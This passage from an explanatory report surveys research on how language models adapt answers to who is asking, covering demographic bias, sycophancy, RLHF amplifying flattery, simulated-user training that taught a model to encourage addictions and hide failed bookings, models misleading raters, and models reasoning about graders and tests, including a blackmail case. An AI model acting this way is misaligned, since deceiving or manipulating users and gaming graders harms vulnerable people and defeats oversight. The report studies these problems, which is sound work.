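To find out whether such pictures matter in ordinary use, researchers have to ask the same question on behalf of different people. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a question to the end of each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations and recorded how likely Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were to answer yes or no. The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, eligibility for benefits and politically charged facts. For another set, the models had to name a starting salary. The right answers shouldn't depend on who is asking, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions.

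In some of these areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and white users or between women and men. Older users got politically conservative answers to factual questions more often than younger users did, and were less likely to be told to see a doctor. Both models suggested lower salaries for non-white users than for white users with the same qualifications.

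"More than half" is the share of questions that showed a detectable difference, however small. Each question had thousands of conversations behind it, so even tiny differences were detectable. The largest average salary gap was a little over $400. For the yes-or-no questions, the consistent differences by gender and ethnicity were mostly within about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers had also chosen the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so these answers were the easiest to change.

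The study also doesn't isolate style, despite its title. The final question was the same for everybody, but the conversations before it differed in subject as well as wording, and some users may have stated their identity outright. If older participants talked more about religion or taxes, the subject could have shifted a model towards conservative answers. The study therefore leaves open whether a picture of the user is responsible. That hardly matters for a rater's purposes, since the conversation so far affects the next answer either way.

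Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested how far the result depends on the kind of cue. They conveyed a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two used earlier conversations, written by people or by a language model. Across 1,666 questions, this produced about 10.5 million answers. One health question illustrates how inconsistent the results were. Google's Gemma 3 answered "yes" without any cue and after any of the earlier conversations, whatever the user's gender. When the user wrote "I am" followed by a gender, the answer became "no" for women, men and non-binary people. When the system prompt stated the gender instead, the answer was "no" for women and men but "yes" for non-binary people.

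Explicit statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues. The average answers for each group were strongly correlated across cues, but the gaps between groups changed enough to alter a study's conclusions. Weeber and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Tonneau and colleagues (2026), which found that dialect and explicit statements had stronger effects than names and earlier conversations. A rater's marked dialect may therefore change the answers they get more than a foreign-sounding name would.

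Subtle cues can have large effects in some settings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had GPT-5 choose between two careers for a user, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. GPT-5 declined over 98% of the requests that began "as a man" or "as a woman", but it answered when the system prompt contained a remembered note that the user played a certain sport. The researchers report that it picked the male job 82.7% of the time after a sport associated with men and 62.5% of the time after one associated with women. (Their chart's caption suggests that the second figure may be the share of *female* jobs, which would make the shift about 45 points instead of 20.) A sport reveals more than gender, and steering a boxer towards physical work may be reasonable. Still, the result shows that a model's refusal to discuss gender is poor evidence that gendered cues don't affect its advice.

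### Less educated and less fluent users

Differences in quality are more worrying than differences in emphasis, because the people who get worse answers may be the least able to notice. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) placed short user biographies before test questions about science and common misconceptions. All the models tested did worse for users with less formal education or weaker English, and worst when both applied. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. The biographies stated each user's background, so the models did not have to infer it.

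Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, varied the writing instead. They took real Chinese requests for help with writing, had a model translate each into English at different levels of proficiency, and gave 5,000 of the results to 34 open models. Another model, which could see a good translation of the request, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Aspects of the request's English, such as vocabulary or organization, were each rated on a four-point scale. Each extra point on one aspect raised the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points, so going from the worst level to the best on that aspect would add about 0.1 to 0.4 points.

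Weaker vocabulary, organization and development of ideas carried over into the answers, but spelling mistakes and bad grammar barely did. A person who asks for help with an email because their English is poor may therefore get one that is correctly spelled but rather thin.

It isn't clear that this involves any picture of the user. A badly organized request is harder to understand, and human checkers rated the translations only 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. Models also tend to continue in the manner of the text before them. A model could produce a thin email for either reason without having placed the writer in any group. Either way, when companies collect ratings across many countries, raters who write less fluent English may be judging systematically worse answers.

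### When the user is a known safety researcher

According to the previous section, the evaluator a model is most likely to recognize is a well-published safety researcher. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested how recognizing the user affects a model's answers. They ran Claude Sonnet models through Claude Code with 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known AI people, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. The model got the identity from an email address and a memory file, so the study did not test whether it could recognize users from their writing.

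The tasks were unrelated to the user. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to requests that might or might not be harmful. With well-known people in AI, Claude gave slightly lower estimates than with ordinary users of the chance that it would act as it had just said (by 1.4 percentage points) and that it could solve the problem (by 1.5). It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. With the invented colleagues, its estimates and grades shifted in the same direction, but by less.

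The main result is that a few people had much larger effects than the average. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, as the user, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to express suspicion of her borderline requests and 8.1 points more likely to give substantive help. With Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of language models, it was 14 points more likely to express suspicion. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall effects.

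Other models besides Claude do this too. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to users with ordinary Gmail addresses, and the drop was significant for 16 of them. None shifted significantly the other way. In a full run with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, safety researchers again took 8 of the top 10 places, but Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first and Askell 45th, so the people treated differently vary by model.

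In the main runs, the models' reasoning rarely mentioned the user's identity (0.84% of trials) or the possibility of a test (1.5%), though the researchers could read only summaries of the Sonnet models' reasoning. Nothing suggests that companies trained these reactions deliberately, and Zhong and colleagues say the effects are not obviously harmful so far. A less confident self-assessment may even be more accurate, and it isn't flattery. But a safety researcher who measures a model's behaviour from a personal account may get figures that don't quite hold for anyone else.

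### Sycophancy, stated and inferred

Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy, is the best-studied way that models adapt their answers to a user. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models a biography that revealed a user's views, then a question on which people disagree. Anthropic's largest model at the time, with 52 billion parameters, chose the answer matching the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about research on language technology. They also tested for "sandbagging" and found that models answered less accurately when users seemed uneducated.

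In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots on questions with right answers. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The chatbots also praised the same argument more when the user had said they liked it.

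A fair measurement must count only changes from correct to incorrect answers, because a user who disagrees is sometimes right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and keeps 60 of those 80 answers after the user suggests a wrong answer to each question. It has given up 20 correct answers, or a quarter of them. If 5 of the 80 would have changed anyway on a second try, the user's pressure accounts for the other 15.

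Sycophancy rates have fallen on some tests and remain high on others. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) gives its main model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Both results predate the strongest models of late 2026. They also measure different things, since a model can keep to a correct arithmetic answer when a user disputes it and still tell users they were right in a family quarrel.

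In nearly all of these tests, the user states their opinion in the text, so a model can repeat it from the last message without forming a picture of the user. To react to an unstated opinion, the model must first guess it from a job, a dialect or a home town, and a wrong guess shifts the answer in the wrong direction. Perez and colleagues' biographies fall between these two cases, since some of them suggest a person's politics through details of their life.

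The evidence for sycophancy is much weaker when the model has to infer the user's views than when the user states them. The conservative answers that older PRISM users received are consistent with sycophancy toward inferred views, but the effects were small and the conversation topics may explain them. In the comparison of six cues, the differences were also larger when the cue was explicit. So a sycophancy rate measured with stated opinions probably overstates the risk for raters who keep their views to themselves, though it is a fair guide for those who write "I think the second proof is fine, but could you check?"

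### Does knowing the reader make a text more persuasive?

A model could also use information about evaluators to change their minds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate an assigned topic with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without them, it had no reliable advantage over people. When GPT-4 had the details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than with human debaters, but this estimate is rough and the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 161%.

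Larger experiments have found much less benefit from personalization. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested political messages written by GPT-4 on 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive, but those tailored to the reader worked no better than the others. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalization added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims and tended to be less accurate.

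The larger studies deserve more weight because they compared personalized with unpersonalized messages from the same kind of model, whereas the debate study's main result compares a model with people. In all three studies, the models received the personal details from questionnaires. A model that had to guess a reader's politics from a few messages would be wrong fairly often, which would shrink any advantage the details give.

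This is reassuring about persuasion but less so about ratings. An answer can win a comparison without changing the rater's beliefs, because it only has to appeal slightly more than the alternative. Agreeing with what the rater already believes may be the easiest way to do that.

### When does good service become tailoring?

One objection is that a good assistant should adapt to its user. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a child than to a colleague, and people don't call that bias. Several participants in the dashboard study trusted the chatbot more when its picture of them was right, and the man who kept getting dresses would have been happier if the chatbot had used a stereotype that fitted him.

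Choi and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that a personalized answer is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. One can apply this by imagining that the answer came with a note explaining what the model assumed and what it changed as a result. Few people would be bothered by "I have given prices in euros because you seem to live in France," but nearly everyone would be bothered by "I have left out the direct flights because you seem to be poor."

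For evaluators, the rule needs an addition, because other people also depend on the answer. A rater may be pleased with an answer that flatters their politics, and might endorse it even after reading the note. But the developer collects the rating to learn what will serve other users, and flattering the rater doesn't help those users. A change to the answer therefore has to be acceptable to whoever relies on the evaluation as well as to the rater.

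| What changes | Assumption about the user | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate in euros | Lives in France | Service, and easy to correct |
| Simpler equations | Teaches 13-year-olds | Service, because the request calls for it |
| Direct flights disappear | Has little money | Tailoring, because the flights exist either way |
| Ten-day trip becomes eight days | Has little money | Tailoring, because the user asked for ten |
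| Lower grade for the same answer | Is a known AI researcher | Tailoring, because the answer is no worse |
| Thinner ideas in an email | Writes weak English | Bad service, but perhaps no assumption at all |

The cases suggest that when requests differ only in a cue about the user, the facts, grades, verdicts and warnings in the answers should stay the same unless the cue is relevant to them, as a pregnancy is to advice about medicines. Examples, units, reading level and tone may differ. Because a model's answers vary even when the request is identical, researchers would also need to repeat each version of a request several times and count only the differences between versions that exceed the differences within them.

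People will still disagree about whether some answers are considerate or tailored. Suppose the maths teacher from the first section submits a weak lesson plan and sounds nervous about it. A model that opens with the plan's one good idea is being considerate, while one that raises the mark from 4 to 7 is tailoring. A model that gives a 4 but leaves out two of the five problems is harder to classify. The teacher couldn't tell from the answer alone that anything was missing, and would have to compare it with the model's answer to someone who submitted the same plan but sounded less nervous.

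## Can training on ratings teach a model to treat raters differently?

Models adapt their answers to the people they talk to, and training on ratings is one possible reason. Some raters like to be corrected when they are wrong, and others like agreement. If prompts contain clues about which kind of rater wrote them, a model that uses the clues gets better ratings than one that ignores them. Training can therefore teach a model to use these clues even if no developer intends it.

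### When does it pay to follow a cue?

Suppose every prompt contains a mistaken claim, and the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Of these raters, 70% prefer an answer that corrects the mistake and 30% prefer one that agrees with it. An answer scores 1 point if it is the kind its rater prefers and 0 if it is not. A model that corrects everyone then scores 0.70 on average, and one that agrees with everyone scores 0.30.

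Now suppose the prompts also contain a cue to the rater's type, such as a doubtful or an insistent tone, which points the right way 80% of the time for both types. In 100 conversations, the raters divide like this:

| Rater | Cue points to correction | Cue points to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers correction | 56 | 14 |
| Prefers agreement | 6 | 24 |

A model that follows the cue pleases 56 + 24 = 80 raters and earns 0.80. It disappoints 14 people who wanted a correction, but it wins over 24 who wanted agreement. In general, agreeing pays when

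P(cue | prefers agreement) / P(cue | prefers correction) > share who prefer correction / share who prefer agreement

The left side is the cue's likelihood ratio, here 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the right side is the threshold, 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33. A cue that was right only 65% of the time would have a ratio of 1.86, below the threshold, so the model would do best to ignore it and correct everyone.

If only 2% of raters prefer agreement, the threshold rises to 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. Following the 80% cue would still earn 0.80, but correcting everyone would earn 0.98. A cue that was equally accurate for both types would have to be right more than 98% of the time to be worth following. A cue that misses many agreement-seekers can still be worth following if other raters rarely show it. If half of the agreement-seekers use a certain phrase and only one in 1,000 of the others do, its ratio is 500, which is above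 the threshold, but acting on the phrase raises the average only from 0.980 to 0.989.

The threshold also assumes that both types of rater care equally. If a model loses three times as many points for contradicting an agreement-seeker as for wrongly agreeing with somebody else, the threshold drops from 49 to about 16. Random inconsistency in the ratings doesn't change the threshold as long as both types are equally inconsistent, but it shrinks the gain, and training may not pick up a small gain.

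### How a reward model picks up the difference

A reward model's only information about the rater comes from the prompt and the answer. If the rater wrote the prompt, cues in it about the rater help predict their choice, so training teaches the reward model to use those cues.

In the example, the agreeing answer wins 24 of 38 comparisons (63%) when the cue points to agreement, and 6 of 62 (10%) when it points to correction. Under the formula from the first section, a reward model that fits these choices gives the agreeing answer a lead of

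ln(24 / 14) = 0.54 points when the cue points to agreement, and
ln(6 / 56) = −2.23 points when it points to correction.

If people other than the prompt's author rate the answers, with the same 70 to 30 split, the agreeing answer wins 30% of the time and its lead is −0.85, whatever the cue. The cue can matter again if these raters try to guess what the prompt's author wanted, as OpenAI asked its contractors to do in 2022.

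The reward model can learn this from a correlation between raters' wording and their choices, without needing to represent types of people. It will then also reward a language model for agreeing with people who write like those raters but have never rated anything.

The next stage of training can exaggerate the pattern. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as training on ratings is usually called. With one agreeing and one correcting answer to choose from, their formula for the ideal result comes down to

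new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × lead)

where β is the strength of the optimization, which is higher when the penalty for drifting from the starting point is weaker. Take a model that agrees with 20% of mistaken users before training, so that its odds are 0.25. With a lead of 0.54 and a β of 5, it ends up agreeing 79% of the time. A 63% majority among the raters has become a larger majority in the answers, and a higher β would push it close to 100%. When the cue points to correction, the same training makes agreement vanishingly rare.

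Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. They took quiz questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection, and had a language model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. So a bias in the reward does carry over into behaviour. But the prompts differed in their questions, not in who was asking, so the experiment can't show whether reward models treat kinds of people differently.

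Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias will be worst when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because people who hold a misconception will tend to pick the answer that shares it. They have not tested this, but a company could do so fairly cheaply by having prompt writers rate the answers to half of their prompts and other people rate the rest.

They also propose remedying this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example, any penalty above 0.54 would make correction the better answer for everyone, while a smaller one would leave the model favouring agreement with only some people. The remedy requires a program that can recognize such agreement, which is hard when the user only hints at the claim or the answer only partly endorses it.

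### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would find such a cue without help. They started from Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training, and put it through repeated rounds of the following loop:

1. The model answers simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 130,000 openings for these conversations.
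2. Another language model plays the user and rates the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down.
4. The training software makes answers like those in the first group more likely and answers like those in the second less likely. The updated model then starts the next round.

The ratings train the language model directly, without a reward model. The researchers ran this training loop in four settings until the ratings stopped rising.

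| Setting | The user's situation | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a habit such as gambling, drinking or theft | Approval | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a flight, room or table, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error, which the user can't see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
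| Advice | Is unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking | The user tries it and, in the simulation, has a good time | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a loaded political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Before training, the model had behaved well except in some of the advice conversations, but within a few rounds it began giving harmful answers, which grew more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

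The experiment most relevant to raters used the therapy setting and mixed two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to answers that approved of their habits, and the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A model trained with 10% gameable users gave very different advice in two conversations that differed only in the user's profile. In both, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through the working week. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take it. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model congratulated him on the three days and suggested exercise or meditation.

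The researchers also had this model write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although in rare cases it wrote about exploiting the user's weaknesses. The researchers call the justifications motivated reasoning and warn that the written reasons may not be the real ones.

Standard tests would not have caught the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Such tests contain few prompts that resemble a gameable user's, so a model that misbehaves only with those users looks normal.

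### How much the profiles gave away

According to the threshold rule, a model needs a cue with a likelihood ratio of about 49 (or less, if those users feel more strongly) to single out 2% of users. The therapy prompts contained such a cue. Each began with notes on the user, presented as the chatbot's memory, that included character traits, so the model didn't have to infer these from spelling or tone. The researchers had instructed Claude to give gameable users traits that implied gullibility or dependence, and to give the others traits that implied independence. The notes on one gameable smoker, for example, describe a man who "tends to follow suggestions without questioning". Hardly any of the other users would have had such a line in their notes, so its likelihood ratio must have been very high.

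The behaviour also arose in follow-up runs with less obvious cues, but half of the users in those runs were gameable, which lowers the threshold to 1. Together, the experiments show that a model can learn to use a nearly perfect cue to a small group or a weaker cue to a large one. They don't show that it could learn to pick out 2% of raters by their writing style.

The selection of conversations may also have helped the model learn to treat raters differently. Only the best-rated and worst-rated sixteenths entered the training data, so conversations from users who give extreme ratings were more likely to be included. A small group with strong feelings can therefore have a disproportionate influence.

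Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in general, but argue that a small minority of users who reward harmful answers is enough to produce the effect. Real people may reward a harmful answer because they enjoy agreement, because they rate it before the consequences arrive, or because they can't see what the chatbot did, as in the booking setting. A few may do it on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread false information through a model's answers. Some commercial chatbots also keep notes on their users, so giving the model a written profile of the user is not far-fetched.

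This argument makes the incentive plausible, but it gives little evidence of how often real training would produce the behaviour. The simulated users were language models instructed to want approval. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices in the advice setting reliably turned out well, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. They tested the 2% mixture only in the therapy setting. Most companies also combine user ratings with other reward signals, which may counteract this incentive.

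The researchers think paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it and so can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. The one exception they name is raters who write the prompts themselves, as in Anthropic's 2022 project.

### Two remedies that half worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful answers in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

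Their second remedy was to have GPT-4o mini veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often helped, but no version was best in every case. In the therapy and politics settings, the vetoes removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

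The worst result came in the booking setting. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for instance by suggesting other dates or destinations. The veto model often failed to veto this, although it had access to the error and had instructions to treat hiding errors from the user as deception. Users may never learn why they were steered away, whereas they would discover a false confirmation when they tried to travel.

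### Answers that mislead everybody

Training can also teach a model to exploit weaknesses that most raters share, without any information about individual raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one built from general chatbot preferences and one from people's judgments of similar answers. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked code with two or three simple tests of their own.

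Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. After training, the models were hardly more correct, but people approved of their work more often. The researchers measured how convincing the errors were by looking at tasks that both versions had got wrong.

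| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code. Its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote, while the earlier model's faulty programs typically failed the first test.

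The evaluators hadn't written the questions, so the models had no information about who would read the answers and couldn't tailor them to individual evaluators. Depending on the task and reward, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after the models were trained than before. That is what one would expect if the models had learned to exploit the limits of anyone who has to check a long story in three minutes.

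A later attempt to replicate part of the study failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models hadn't seen the stories at all. A model in that position can't learn to be right, so sounding right is the only thing left for it to learn. (Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users, so he is no sceptic about the general danger.)

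When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The cuts therefore can't fully explain that pattern, although the researchers write at one point that the missing text was entirely responsible. They re-examined only one of the three combinations of task and reward this way, and they didn't repeat the human evaluations.

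Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real raters, who have no time to check a long source. The second point is partly convincing. Their evaluators did accept more wrong answers, whatever the faults in the code, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary training produces models with this effect. The results are better evidence for a narrower claim, that training rewards persuasion when neither the model nor its grader can tell which answer is right. That could well happen when a model works on problems too hard for its raters.

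### Chatbots trained on their own users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot partly on users' clicks. Users could mark an answer with a heart, and did so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts from the answer, the user's latest prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The reward model therefore had quite a lot of the rater's own writing to base its prediction on.

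They then used this prediction as a third reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts increased their number by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased it by 28%. The model's tone became bubblier. Since people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, too much of this training also led the model to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat, and the reward model tended to give refusals lower scores even when they were appropriate.

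Meta's reward model had enough information to learn that different kinds of people give hearts for different things. But the increase in hearts isn't evidence of tailoring, because a model that was warmer to everyone could also have produced it.

The best-known case of sycophancy is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which reached all ChatGPT users by April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the older version on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it wrote that several changes, including a new reward for thumbs-up clicks, had each looked beneficial separately but together seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI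 calls this an early assessment, and because it changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed.

Before the launch, some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The users' approval was weak reassurance because the trial partly measured thumbs-up clicks, which the training had rewarded. OpenAI later said the decision to launch was wrong and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

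The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass a leading company's checks and reach the public, but not that GPT-4o flattered some users more than others because of who they were. The closest evidence is OpenAI's remark that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though the company says it has no evidence of a broad effect.

### Do real users reward harmful answers?

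*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence on whether real people give the kind of ratings that Williams and colleagues simulated. The researchers used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to the model. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it scripted romantic messages word for word, and some users later regretted sending them.

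Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than average. This supports the assumption that some users reward answers that are bad for them, but does not prove it, because the users who click are self-selected and the software measured potential rather than actual harm.

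About one in 300 of the conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. If exactly those users rewarded harmful agreement and everyone else rewarded good advice, a cue would have to be 299 times as likely in their conversations as in others before responding to it with harmful agreement improved a model's ratings. Few turns of phrase would be that distinctive, but an outright confession of despair could be. The researchers' software recognized these users from the text of the conversations alone, which a chatbot also reads.

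Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on real people's ratings and then checks whether it has learned to treat recognizable kinds of people differently, which would settle the question. Recent work does show that many models will exploit a person's weakness when given a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) set up 15 models as customer-service assistants and gave each one hidden instructions from the business to push the option it would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant always recommended the refund without the instruction, but when given it, cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

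Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way. Among the nine open models, customers who mentioned money trouble faced such pressure 10.4 percentage points more often than those who said money was no issue, after adjusting for how often it happened without the instruction. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject faced slightly less pressure than those who said they knew a lot.

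These models were following an instruction, so the results are not evidence of what models learn from ratings. They matter because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes tries, and most of these models need no further training to use a customer's troubles to sell to them. The clear exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which pushed the business's option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

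## Do current models reason about what their graders want?

Training on ratings can change a model's habits even if the model never considers who or what assigns its scores, but some recent models do consider this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, asked a model from late in its training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained some apparently stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

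This model knew that a grader existed and had a belief about what the grader rewarded, but nothing suggests that it knew which person, company or program the grader was. A model can have any of these pieces of knowledge without the next, and nearly all the current evidence concerns the first two.

A model can recognize that it is being tested without knowing how to pass. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how AI systems respond to being judged, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognized a scenario as artificial. When it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise, it acted unethically more often. In one case it concluded that blackmail was the solution.

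### What models write about their graders

In tabletop games, players "metagame" when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) applies the word to models that reason, correctly or not, about feedback or oversight outside the scenario they are given. For example, in a test of whether it would falsify records, a model speculated that another language model might be scoring how believable its answer was.

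OpenAI examined copies of its o3 model saved during capability training, before any safety training. Over this period, the model remarked that it was in an alignment test in a growing share of its answers to such tests, from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tests of that kind. It never made such remarks in ordinary capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense became more common in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming rose steadily in the record-keeping test while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

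Later safety training had mixed effects. In the record-keeping test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers at the end of capability training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, metagaming hardly changed (62.1% to 58.3%). In a test where the model learned that a high score would block its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Even the improvement in the record-keeping test is ambiguous, because OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for better reasons or stopped writing the old reasons down.

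Metagaming seems to be rare in everyday use. OpenAI found it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. Staff confirmed these cases by hand, so few should be false alarms, but the figures leave out any metagaming the models didn't write down.

The same work suggests caution about the third kind of knowledge, the grader's identity, because a model that names its tester may have recognized only the type of test. The testing organization METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realized it was being tested but named the wrong organization, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The o3 copies also wrote "Redwood" in their reasoning, more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a label for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing.

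### Planting opposite beliefs

Written reasoning is a poor measure of how much a model cares about its grader. A model can act on a belief without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt isn't reliable either, because a capable model may suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, planted the belief through training instead:

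1. They chose two ways of doing the same job. In the programming language Python, for example, a "list comprehension" builds a list in one line, while a "for-loop" builds it step by step.
2. They prepared documents in the style of research papers, news articles and textbooks. These present it as a fact that graders reward comprehensions while some other authority prefers loops. The other authority is the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation.
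3. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on matching documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each one used comprehensions.

The result is the difference between the two copies:

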